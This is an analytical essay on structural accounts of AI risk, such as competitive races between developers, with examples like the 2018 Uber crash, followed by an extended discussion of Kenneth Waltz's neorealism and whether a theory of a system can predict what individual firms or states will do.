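# What structural claims about AI risk can and cannot predict about particular developers and governments

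## What structural claims about AI risk say, and two questions to ask of them

A structural claim about the risks of artificial intelligence attributes a danger more to the situation AI developers and governments are in than to what any one of them is like. The most familiar example is the claim that competition leads AI developers to cut safety work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, makes a cautious version of this claim. It says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, and that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. It adds that countries may face a similar trade-off, particularly if they think others are not adopting comparable safety measures.

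*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how pressure to reduce safety testing spreads among companies. This can happen even if none of them wants less safety. One company reduces its testing to release a model sooner. Its competitors then come under pressure to reduce theirs, and they may cut planned evaluations short to respond when a rival announces a breakthrough.

Structure here means the arrangement of actors and incentives that constrains every actor in a system. It includes how many competitors there are, what they gain by being first, who bears the losses when something goes wrong, and whether anyone can impose rules on all of them. A structural claim is a claim that an outcome results from this arrangement and would tend to occur even with different actors.

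Suppose the claim about competition is true. We can then ask why the field as a whole drifts towards less safety work, or whether a particular frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability) will cut its safety work next year. The first question is about a system outcome, which results from the interaction of many actors, and the second is about an actor choice, which is what one named company or state decides to do. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Competition puts pressure on every company, but companies under the same pressure differ in their finances and their leaders, and one firm can raise its standards while standards fall across the industry.

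Even the claim about the field is conditional. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that competitive behaviour that is rational for each participant need not produce the best level of safety for all of them, but that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the result. Some experimental evidence also suggests that participants can behave differently under the same rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two participants competed under the same rules and chose between safe and unsafe development, while the experimenters varied the private cost of taking risks. It reports that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. The game is idealised and far removed from a company's boardroom, but someone who knew only its rules would have struggled to predict which player would take the risk.

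### Structure beside accident and misuse

The structural view entered the discussion of AI through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, for instance to make deepfakes for political disruption. Accidents meant that a system behaved in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools, and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

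People who see a risk as misuse or accident imagine that harm would be much less likely if one agent behaved differently, such as a malicious person with other motives or without access to the tool, or a more patient or more competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations the level of risk "would basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently.

Their claim in that sentence is narrower than it might seem. It is about the level of risk, so one person's actions may still have decided whether a particular disaster happened. It is also about changing one agent, so changing many agents together could still have a large effect, and this is the remedy they go on to recommend. Finally, it covers only "many situations", so someone still has to show that AI development, with its small number of leading companies, is one of them.

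They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, reworks the image and supplies a reason that the original leaves implicit. Many hikers might set off the avalanche, so one hiker's good sense changes little, and preventing it by managing hikers would mean stopping them all. The comparison also fits the two questions about AI developers. Someone who has studied the slope can warn that it will probably slide this winter without knowing which hiker will set it off. To say anything about a particular hiker, they would need to know something about that hiker.

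Dafoe also co-authored a stricter formulation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from highly capable AI, defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Under this definition, changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Whether a given harm would have happened anyway is harder to establish than how likely harm is, which was the subject of the 2019 sentence, because it requires some account of how else the harm would have come about.

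### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the structural perspective to examine both how a technology can change the incentives around it and how existing incentives can change the way people build and use the technology.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War to illustrate how technology can affect structure. On a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the war's outbreak and scope. Their timetables interlocked, so governments had to decide on mobilisation quickly and could not mobilise partially. Many argue that most decisions in the crisis were defensive and that uncertainty was high. The railways worked as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates a mechanism but proves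 rather little about the war.

Their main AI example has the same form. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI lets one state collect and process data well enough to track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state can no longer count on striking back. In a crisis it then has a reason to escalate first, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of such a war even if no AI system were used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is. They mention similar worries about cyber operations, where AI may help attackers more than defenders, and about monopoly, job displacement and the erosion of privacy.

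Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a fatal crash to illustrate the effect of structure on AI. In March 2018 a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. By their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

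The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation nine months after the article appeared, and its findings only partly fit the structural reading. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so there was a real technical failure. Uber had also deactivated the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. But the board judged the probable cause to be that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone. An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. The board attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture, and also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside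 a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not mention competition among car developers. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a long chain of actions and decisions, as reported in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), but those he described were within one organisation.

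So in this crash one agent's behaviour probably did make the difference. That is compatible with what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, since with the braking disabled and operators prone to inattention, a lapse by somebody else on another night could have killed another pedestrian. The harder point for a structural reading is that a single company was able to lower the risk. After the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this added a layer of safety. The competition to build self-driving cars had not gone away. (The test is not a clean one, because the death itself had changed what Uber stood to lose.)

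An actor-level cause is one inside a single actor, such as its safety culture, its leaders' beliefs, its institutions or its finances. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the career pressure on Uber's engineers as a structural pressure, and for an engineer it was part of the surroundings. But for anyone comparing Uber with other car developers, that pressure is a fact about Uber. Anyone making a structural claim therefore has to specify which system it is about. In claims about a race between AI developers, the system is the field of developers, so whatever happens inside each company is at the actor level.

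Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change a whole industry's incentives through regulation and liability. No authority above states exists to do the same between countries or to enforce their agreements. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, even when there is no disorder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate its effect with autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew the accident risks of these weapons well, and thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines left it at a disadvantage.

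### Structural causes and responsibility

The forum post treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, not as a separate class of risks, so a risk can have structural causes and still be partly someone's fault. The Uber crash had structural causes and also involved some incompetence. If publication incentives help spread language models and someone then uses them for mass misinformation, the harm involves both a structural cause and malice. Other cases need neither incompetence nor malice, such as a future in which competent and well-meaning actors gradually hand control to AI systems because they can find no other way to stay competitive. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives matter to a given risk.

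The author of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later put the point more plainly in reply to a reader, saying that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of the three. The reader had objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, arguing that the engineers could hardly have failed to see that they were making the car less safe. Another comment pointed to the grades of blame that lawyers use, from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Most of those grades cover people who meant no harm but are still responsible.

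In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, much as with climate change, but that the people who develop and deploy the technology still should have known better, and good intentions do not excuse them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "structural" sounds as though no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that without the structural framing people would expect greater care by developers to solve the problem, and would overlook the incentives that discourage such care.

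Two years later, a figure in the Google DeepMind paper whose first author is Shah described structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault". The counterfactual does not support this added claim about fault. Suppose ten companies each release a badly tested model, and any one of the releases would have been enough to cause the damage. No single company's restraint would have prevented the damage, but all ten may have been reckless.

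Experts seem able to believe both that competition drives AI risk and that particular kinds of actors are responsible for addressing it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, showing them each other's reasons between rounds. "Competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. The specialists put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years at 16.6 per cent if present practices continue. Yet they assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings concern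 kinds of actors, so they do not show that any named company could lower the risk by itself. Nor do they contradict the counterfactual that the risk would remain if one developer acted differently, because developers acting together can change a risk that none could change alone.

### Waltz and the same problem among states

Scholars of international relations debated the difference between explaining a system and explaining its members' behavior long before the issue came up for AI. The central figure is Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism, also called structural realism. Waltz started from anarchy, meaning the absence of a government above states, and from states' wish to survive, and tried to explain outcomes that recur across the state system. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), he argued that such a theory explains why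 similarly placed states, chiefly those of comparable power, behave alike despite their internal differences. Explaining why they behave differently requires a theory of foreign policy, which would include actor-level causes (Waltz calls them "unit-level"). He added that outside pressure seldom dominates a state's internal disposition. By the same reasoning, a sound theory of competition among AI companies could explain a general fall in safety standards without predicting what any one company will do next year.

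Many of Waltz's readers wanted his theory to make testable predictions about particular states. Jackson observes in *Analyticism* that almost all the debate over the 1979 book has involved attempts to get such predictions by supplementing its spare account of structure, for example with individual perceptions or domestic politics.

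## How Waltz's theory explains outcomes of the state system

*Theory of International Politics* mainly argues against theories that Waltz called reductionist, which explain what happens among states only by what the states, or the people in them, are like. In these theories, aggressive governments, capitalist economies or ambitious leaders cause war, and peace would follow if enough countries had better ones. Waltz thought these theories had failed so often that some of the causes had to lie elsewhere. Ruggie's early review of the book, *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, opens with the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a society has characteristics beyond those of its individual members.

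### The argument from recurrence

Set out as premises, Waltz's argument runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes, such as war, arms races and rival alliances, recur throughout the history of independent states.
2. The states that produce these outcomes differ greatly in government, economy, ideology and intentions.
3. If the outcomes came only from the characteristics of states, they would change as those characteristics changed.
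4. They change much less than that, so the characteristics of states cannot be the whole explanation.
5. Some of the causes must therefore lie in the structure of the system.

Waltz gives some of the evidence in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a shorter restatement from 1988. States with very different economies, customs and ideologies have all fought wars, and so have tribes, petty principalities, empires and street gangs. Explanations based on how states interact do not fit outcomes much better. Many historians blame the First World War on two closely matched coalitions, while many blame the Second on the failure of some states to combine against a stronger alliance. Waltz also writes in the 1979 book that results seldom match what leaders intend, whether they want to make peace or trouble.

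In *Interview with Ken Waltz* (Halliday and Rosenberg, 1998), Waltz calls it "unchallengeable" that the attributes of actors do not correspond directly to the outcomes of their interactions. Even if he is right, the recurrence of an outcome doesn't establish a common cause. House fires recur every year, but lightning may explain one, faulty wiring another and arson a third. All of them require air and something that burns. Anarchy is a similar background condition in Waltz's first book, *Man, the State, and War* (1959), where wars occur because nothing prevents them. Such a condition helps explain why wars keep happening, but not how often to expect them. Waltz's 1979 theory makes the stronger claim that anarchy pushes states into conduct they might not otherwise choose. To support this claim, Waltz needs to explain how anarchy pushes states, because a record of recurring outcomes is not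 enough.

### A trait that all the actors share

A more direct objection is that differences among states can rule out only the characteristics that differ as causes of war. If all states, or all the people who might lead them, shared the same aggressive tendency, wars could recur under both monarchies and republics even if the system contributed nothing.

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, believed something close to this. He traced conflict partly to competition for scarce goods and partly to an innate desire for power, and tended to treat the desire as more basic. In *Structural realism, classical realism and human nature*, Chris Brown observes that readers now see Waltz as breaking with this older tradition, though readers in 1979 did not. Brown finds a real disagreement between Waltz and the older tradition over human nature.

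Johnson and Thayer, in *The evolution of offensive realism*, give the objection a biological basis. Offensive realism is the version of neorealism which holds that states seek as much power as they can get because that is the surest way to be safe. Johnson and Thayer argue that its main behavioural assumptions (self-help, the pursuit of power and fear of outsiders) describe traits that humans evolved over millions of years with no authority above their groups. They find similar behaviour in other primates. For example, chimpanzees from Ngogo in Uganda killed 18 of their neighbours over about ten years, then took over the land and enlarged their territory by more than a fifth. On this view, humans will act like offensive realists even inside a state, as far as its constraints allow, and anarchy only removes those constraints.

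But that supports much of Waltz's point. If people with the same evolved traits behave differently when a government constrains them, then the presence or absence of a government is one cause of what happens. Waltz had answered earlier theories of human nature similarly. According to *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025), he objected that human aggressiveness visibly varies, which mirrors Jean-Jacques Rousseau's criticism of Thomas Hobbes. In the 1959 book, Waltz remarked that if human nature caused the war in 1914, it must also have caused the peace in 1910.

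Anarchy also existed in 1910, however, and a constant cannot explain a variation at any level of analysis. The part of Waltz's structure that varies is the number of great powers. The best available way to assess the effect of anarchy itself is to compare life inside states with relations among them. That contrast is not clear-cut, because Waltz concedes in his 1979 book that the most destructive wars in the hundred years after Napoleon's defeat took place within states.

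Waltz has a better reply, which uses what scholars call the security dilemma to show that fierce competition does not require an innate lust for power. Suppose every state wants only to be safe. If one arms for its own defence, its neighbours cannot be sure what the arms are for, so they arm too, and the first state takes this as confirmation that it had reason to worry. The argument leaves open whether people do have an innate lust for power. If they do, war may have two causes, each sufficient on its own, and we can't tell from the recurrence of wars how much either contributes.

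The reply also depends on a trait that states share, the wish to survive. States that did not care about surviving would have no reason to arm in this way. Clarkson adds that the actors must be able to worry about what others will do later, and concludes that anarchy alone is not enough to produce the competition.

So the argument from recurrence shows that differences between states cannot explain what they keep doing in common, but it does not show that the common element is purely structural. A structural claim about AI companies faces the same difficulty. If every frontier developer cut its safety work, the cause might be competition or a belief that their founders happened to share, and the fact that they all did it would not show which. We would learn more from how a company with different beliefs behaved under the same competition, or how the same companies behaved once competition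 eased.

### What the theory explains and what it leaves open

Waltz uses "explain" in a limited sense. In his 1979 book, he writes that a theory of international politics should show why outcomes stay within a certain range, why patterns of behaviour recur, and why events repeat even when few or none of the actors like them.

Past attempts to dominate Europe show the range of outcomes most clearly. France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler, each threatened to become dangerously strong, and Waltz recounts that an opposing coalition turned it back each time. Lasting domination by one power therefore falls outside the range that the theory leads us to expect. Within that range, the details can vary, including which states join the coalition, how soon, and with what losses. Arms races and alliances are the recurring patterns of behaviour, and the security dilemma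 shows how states can repeat a contest that none of them wanted.

The range of outcomes can also change with the number of great powers. When there are several, Waltz expects the main danger to be miscalculation, because it is unclear who threatens whom and who will respond. With two, each watches the other closely and the main danger is overreaction. Waltz thinks miscalculation is worse, because overreaction leads at worst to spending on unnecessary arms and perhaps some limited wars.

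None of this explains why a particular war broke out. Waltz says that to explain that, we have to look at the situations, characters and interactions of the states involved. More generally, he writes in his 1979 book that we can describe and understand the pressures on states from the structure of the system, but we cannot predict how states will react without knowing their internal dispositions. In an interview with Halliday and Rosenberg, he says that explaining anything in the real world requires both the theory and knowledge from outside it, including a good deal of history and domestic politics.

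Waltz's treatment of nuclear weapons shows how much this outside knowledge can matter. A state that can strike back after any attack gains no further security by adding to its arsenal, so the relative size of arsenals becomes irrelevant. By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had both had this ability for a long time, yet both kept adding weapons. Waltz calls this a puzzle that can only be solved by looking inside the two countries. Two similarly placed states did the same thing, and by his own account the structure was not the reason. Similar conduct is therefore weak evidence of a structural cause unless one can also identify the pressure that produced it.

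Nuclear weapons also changed the outcome. Waltz classes changes in military technology as unit-level changes, and holds that this one brought the probability of major war among nuclear states close to zero. Anarchy remained, but major war, one of its most regular effects, had largely disappeared among the most powerful states. Waltz is sensible to accept this, but it makes his theory compatible with both recurring war and a long peace, so it is hard to refute with either.

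### Socialization and competition

Waltz says in his 1979 book that a structure is an arrangement and doesn't act. He holds that it affects behaviour only indirectly, through two processes he calls socialization and competition.

Socialization starts when actors deal with each other repeatedly. Each adjusts to the other, and the relationship takes on a character that neither can control alone. Waltz's example is George and Martha, the couple who torment each other in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* In a larger group, the members develop norms. They praise those who conform and may ridicule those who don't, and the nonconformists then either conform or leave. As a result, the members behave more alike than they are. An outsider who saw only their behaviour would underestimate how much they differ, and could be surprised when the pressure to conform weakened.

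Competition can make actors alike without any shared norms. Waltz describes it with firms. Some firms offer a product that is better or cheaper than others do, whether through intelligence, hard work or luck. Their rivals lose customers and profits, and must either copy them or eventually go bankrupt. The survivors come to resemble one another in organisation, production and marketing. Nobody has to intend this pattern, and many of the firms may not even be trying to maximise profit. This is selection, the process by which a system rewards some conduct and punishes or removes actors that depart from it. (The rewards and punishments come from customers and rivals going about their own business, since the market itself is no more an agent than the state system is.)

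*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces this reasoning to mid-twentieth-century economists who borrowed from evolutionary biology. Evidence had accumulated that managers did not, and perhaps could not, make the calculations that standard theory assumed. In 1950, Armen Alchian proposed that economists instead study which kinds of conduct survive in a market environment. Stephen Enke compared entrepreneurs with houseflies on a cold night. We don't think the flies that end up in a warm house have better judgement, because others just as clever are dying outside. Waltz cites neither economist in his 1979 book, but Rendall considers their influence unmistakable.

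This ancestry helps explain why Waltz's theory doesn't require governments to be rational. A state may misunderstand its position, or act from pride or religious conviction, but under the theory, conduct that happens to suit the system should still become more common. The economists' version depends on failure having serious consequences, though, and Rendall and others doubt that selection works strongly among states, since few are ever destroyed.

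Rendall classifies imitation as socialization and limits competition to the elimination of the unfit, while the passage on firms in the 1979 book treats copying a successful rival as part of competition. The difference matters for explaining why a state has changed. A government may copy its enemy's artillery because it fears defeat, while rejecting everything else the enemy stands for, or it may adopt the manners of other governments because it wants them to accept it. Both kinds of imitation make states more alike, but the same remedies may not work for both.

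### The balance of power as a worked case

Waltz applies both processes to the balance of power, the tendency of states to offset each other's strength. He assumes that each state is a single actor that wants at least to survive and may want to dominate all the others. A state can strengthen itself internally, such as through economic growth, armaments and better strategy, or externally, chiefly through alliances. The theory applies only where two or more states exist side by side under anarchy.

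In Waltz's theory, when one state or alliance grows stronger, the others build up their own forces or join together because they can't rely on anyone to protect them. States that fail to do this, or do it badly, put themselves in danger. Enough states act out of fear of this danger that their combined strength tends to offset the threat. A balance forms even if each state would have preferred superiority for itself. Waltz expects states to restore the balance in some way when something upsets it, but he does not expect any particular balance to last.

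Waltz derives a constraint on all states from assumptions about each of them, much as economists derive the behaviour of a market from assumptions about firms. Donnelly (2023) notes in *Structural Theory* that Waltz's account of structure still predominates in the study of international relations, but judges it "thoroughly analytic" despite its systemic starting point.

The clearest evidence that structure affects outcomes is a comparison in Waltz's 1979 book of states with politicians competing to lead a party. Once one candidate looks likely to win, most of the others hurry to join the winning side, because losing does not threaten their safety and they can share in the rewards. States that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. The competitors are ambitious in both cases, but they face very different consequences if they lose. The comparison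 is loose, but it does vary the structure, unlike a list of wars.

Halliday and Rosenberg's interview gives a good historical example. Germany and Austria-Hungary formed an alliance in 1879. France and Russia began working towards their own in 1889 and concluded it in 1894. The French chief of staff reasoned that the two countries would roughly balance their rivals if they allied, and that Germany and Austria-Hungary would dominate if they didn't. The theory would lead one to expect this alliance between a republic and an autocracy. But it came fifteen years after the rival alliance, and an observer in 1885 could reasonably have said that no balance was forming. That would not have shown the theory to be wrong, because the theory gives no date by which a balance must form.

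The French general evidently thought in terms of a balance, but Waltz tells Halliday and Rosenberg that statesmen don't have to. They react to their situation, and they suffer if they react badly. His example is Benito Mussolini, who allied Italy with a stronger neighbour and suffered for it. The theory says a weaker state should avoid such an alliance, but it allows for a leader who ignores that pressure.

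In the 1979 book Waltz gives examples of states growing alike. In an example of competition, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz argued around 1900 that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with similar ships and a similar naval doctrine. The early Soviet government set out to defy the system. Leon Trotsky, its first foreign minister, planned to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then shut the ministry down. But by 1922 Lenin was sending a conventional diplomat, Georgy Chicherin, to a conference in Genoa and advising him to avoid big words. Chicherin came to terms with Germany, an ideological enemy that was also an outcast. Waltz counts this as socialization, but he also says the Bolsheviks felt the pressures of competition, so the two processes are hard to separate here. He predicts from this case that the more deeply a nonconformist state is involved in the system, the sooner it will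 conform.

The theory as a whole is harder to test. If states that balance and states that suffer for failing to balance both count in its favour, only a state that fails to balance and does not suffer can count against it. Waltz admits that the predicted balance is loosely defined, which makes it difficult to say that any given distribution of power refutes the theory. He recommends looking at hard cases, in which states had strong reasons of their own to behave differently. The United States rearmed after the Second World War although it had just dismantled an enormous military machine, and the Soviet Union kept about three million men under arms while much of the country lay in ruins. These cases are more persuasive than an alliance that both partners wanted anyway, but they show only that two states responded to the pressure, not that most states would.

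### Markets and firms

The comparison with economics also shows the limits of Waltz's claims. Firms create a market by pursuing their own interests, and the market then constrains all of them. A theory of the market assumes that firms want profits and derives outcomes from the number of sellers and the terms on which they compete, regardless of who sits on each firm's board. Explaining why two companies in the same market behave differently requires a theory of the firm.

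Suppose a producer with much lower costs enters an industry. A theory of the market leads us to expect lower prices and trouble for high-cost producers. We can't use it to predict whether one of those producers will cut wages, merge with a rival, make something else or close down. To predict that, we would need to know about its debts, its managers and what else its factories can make.

Waltz holds that a theory of international politics does not require a theory of foreign policy, just as a theory of the market does not require a theory of the firm. His theory can describe the conditions a state's policy will have to cope with, but not how the state will cope. In his 1979 book, he calls expecting it to do both "the opposite of the reductionist error". Reductionists infer what will happen among states from the character of those states and leave out the system, while people who make the opposite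 error infer what a given state will do from the system and leave out the state. Waltz compares this to expecting the theory of gravitation to explain the wayward path of a falling leaf.

Fred Halliday, one of the interviewers, asked why there could not be another kind of theory that combined domestic and international politics. Waltz saw no logical reason against such a theory, but said that nobody had yet produced one.

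A theory of the market does support some expectations about firms, so the two kinds of theory are less distinct than the analogy suggests. Waltz allows that behaviour becomes predictable to the extent that a system limits the freedom of its members, and in his 1979 book he expects similarly placed states to behave similarly, though not identically. A wheat farmer among thousands has to accept the market price, but Waltz compares the state system to an oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers. He returned to this comparison in his 1996 reply to critics. A large firm with a few rivals can hold its price for a while or gamble on a new product, and a great power has at least as much freedom to choose.

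## Whether a theory of the system is also a theory of foreign policy

Many scholars who accepted Waltz's account of the state system also wanted to use it to explain the policies of particular states. Colin Elman defended this use of it in *Horses for Courses: Why Not Neorealist Theories of Foreign Policy?* (*Security Studies*, 1996). Waltz replied in the same issue, writing of his theory, "My old horse cannot run the course and will lose if it tries."

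Waltz then conceded that a theory of international politics can "limp along", explaining some matters of foreign policy while leaving many others aside. The 1979 book answers some questions about foreign policy, usually without much precision. Waltz denied only that this made it a "dual theory", meaning a theory of both international politics and foreign policy. So the quarrel is partly over how much a theory has to explain about a state's policy to count as a theory of foreign policy, and partly over how much neorealism can explain.

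### Elman's three ways and Waltz's replies

Waltz's reply reports three ways that, according to Elman, scholars have tried to get from neorealism to the policies of particular states.

One way to turn neorealism into a theory of foreign policy is to leave domestic politics out and sharpen the theory's concepts until its predictions improve. Elman's example is Stephen Walt's work on alliances. In Waltz's theory, states balance against power. Walt proposed that they balance against threats, and judged how threatening a state was by its total resources, nearness, offensive forces and apparent intentions. This helps explain why, after 1945, most of Western Europe allied with the United States, the strongest state in the world, against a Soviet Union that was weaker but closer and looked more aggressive. Elman also thought neorealists had confused matters by not settling whether states want to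 expand or only to defend themselves.

Waltz had two objections. First, all theories, including those in economics and the natural sciences, leave their variables underspecified, and researchers supply the specifics when they test or apply them. Second, threats and motives bring in facts about individual states, so adding them creates a different theory rather than sharpening the old one. The second objection is convincing for a state's intentions but less so for distance, which is not a characteristic of any government, although it isn't part of Waltz's structure either. Even if Waltz is right that Walt's theory is a different one, someone who wants to know which alliances will form should use whichever theory predicts them better.

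Scholars have kept asking for this kind of refinement. In correspondence with Rosato and Parent published in 2018, Fiammenghi called for work that would make Waltz's hypotheses falsifiable, and for research into how a state's size and geography affect the security constraints it faces.

Another way is to use the theory unchanged and make only probabilistic predictions, knowing that the omitted factors may affect the result. Elman wrote that some neorealists, including Waltz, think actor-level causes matter but refuse to include them in their analysis. Waltz replied that this group has no members, because no realist believes one can analyse a state's foreign policy without looking inside the state. His reply corrects Elman's description but doesn't show that the method fails. A doctor who knows only a patient's age can give rough odds of heart disease without thinking that age is all that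 matters, and can revise the odds when test results arrive. Whether neorealism can support such odds is a separate question.

The remaining way is to add a few domestic variables to the theory. Elman saw three possible drawbacks. The theory would be less simple, it might no longer be neorealist, and it might become what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a regressive problem shift, in which researchers keep adjusting a theory to accommodate its failures and the adjustments predict nothing new. The first and third did not trouble Waltz, who cared more about a theory's explanatory power than its simplicity and had no wish to conform to Lakatos's ideas about research programmes.

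Waltz did think that nobody had worked out how to fit the new variables into the theory. A theory, he wrote, "is not a collection of variables", and anyone who adds one has to show how it belongs in a coherent whole. Suppose a scholar explains Britain's slow rearmament in the 1930s by public opinion, and the Soviet pact with Germany in 1939 by Stalin's beliefs. Both explanations may be correct. But unless the scholar can also say when public opinion outweighs an external danger, and when a leader's beliefs do, we have learned nothing about how another state will act. *Explaining why state X made a certain move last Tuesday* (Wivel 2005) identifies this as the first challenge for realists who study foreign policy, who have to combine structure with other variables without ending up with ad hoc arguments. Neoclassical realism, which starts from a state's relative power and adds actor-level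 causes, is the main attempt to meet this challenge.

Waltz's objection is stronger here than it was against Walt because it concerns what we can do with the result, but it applies only to careless additions.

### Theory and analysis

Much of the reply to Elman depends on Waltz's distinction between theory and analysis: "Much is included in an analysis; little is included in a theory." A theory isolates a few causes and shows how they are connected. An analysis explains or forecasts events, using a theory together with many facts and a good deal of judgement. Waltz therefore rejected the idea that one makes predictions by inferring particular events from a theory.

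Someone trying in 1890 to forecast the alliance between France and Russia needed more than balance-of-power theory. Germany had just declined to renew its own treaty with Russia, and French investors had begun lending to the Russian government. Both facts made an alliance more likely, while the tsar's dislike of republics made it less likely. None of these facts belongs in a theory of the state system, but a forecast that left them out would have been poor.

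Waltz thought that external pressure seldom dominates what states do, and in 1996 he added that a theory of international politics can explain their behavior only in the rare cases when it does. Some readers wrongly thought he claimed that structure determines what states do. Logan, defending realists against this reading, cites a 1992 essay in which Fareed Zakaria wrote that for neorealists "systemic pressures determine states' foreign policy behavior."

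That concession seems to conflict with the opening of the same article, where Waltz says that the theory explains why similarly placed states behave similarly. If external pressure seldom dominates, there should be little similar behaviour for it to explain. But both statements can be true if external pressure pushes many states in the same direction, and so explains part of what they have in common, without being strong enough to determine what any one of them does. Waltz's wording supports this reading, since the passage about dominant pressures is about whether the theory is sufficient for "unambiguous foreign-policy predictions", and a cause can be informative without being sufficient for those.

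### Competition among the few

In his 1996 reply, Waltz took the comparison between states and large firms further. He wrote that under perfect competition, economists can predict behaviour precisely and don't need theories of the firm.

In 1933 E. H. Chamberlin and Joan Robinson separately published books on imperfect competition. In an oligopoly, each seller can influence the market and manoeuvre among its rivals. Economists can say some useful things about such firms but, in Waltz's words, "nothing for sure". These theories of imperfect competition created the need for theories of the firm.

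A textbook calculation illustrates how wide the gap can be. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price at which buyers will take a total quantity Q is 100 − Q. If the firms keep undercutting each other until a further cut would mean a loss, the price falls to 10. If each chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given, each makes 30 units and the price is 40. If they collude to maximise joint profit, they make 45 units in total and the price is 55. The number of sellers, their costs and the demand are the same in all three cases. Those facts make a price of 90 implausible, but to know whether to expect 10, 40 or 55, we also need to know how the firms compete and whether they trust each other.

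The example supports Waltz on foreign policy, since the market sets limits and leaves the firms room to choose within them. It also counts against a strict division in which a theory of the system explains outcomes and a theory of the actors explains choices, because in the calculation the outcome is as uncertain as the choices. Waltz accepted this for oligopoly, writing that both the behaviour of the firms and the market outcomes are indeterminate. If the state system resembles an oligopoly, a theory of the system will often give only a range of outcomes, and narrowing that range will require some knowledge of the actors.

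### Fearon's answer

James Fearon (1998) argued in *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations* that a theory of foreign policy, in the core sense of the phrase, explains some aspect of states' foreign policies or of their direct results. Waltz's theory meets this standard, even if it leaves out most of what diplomats do, because it explains why balances of power keep forming, and these balances result directly from foreign policies such as arming and making alliances.

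Fearon held that Waltz could deny this only by using "theory of foreign policy" in one of five narrower senses. Waltz's own writing shows how demanding such senses can be. In his 1979 book, he admits that balance-of-power theory does not explain why a certain state made a certain move last Tuesday (the line from which Wivel took a title), which suggests that a theory of foreign policy would have to explain single decisions. In his 1996 reply, he says such a theory must be about the performance of governments and explain why similarly placed states differ. Elsewhere in the reply, he seems to require unambiguous predictions. Neorealism fails all these tests, but a theory can fail them and still explain some aspect of foreign policy.

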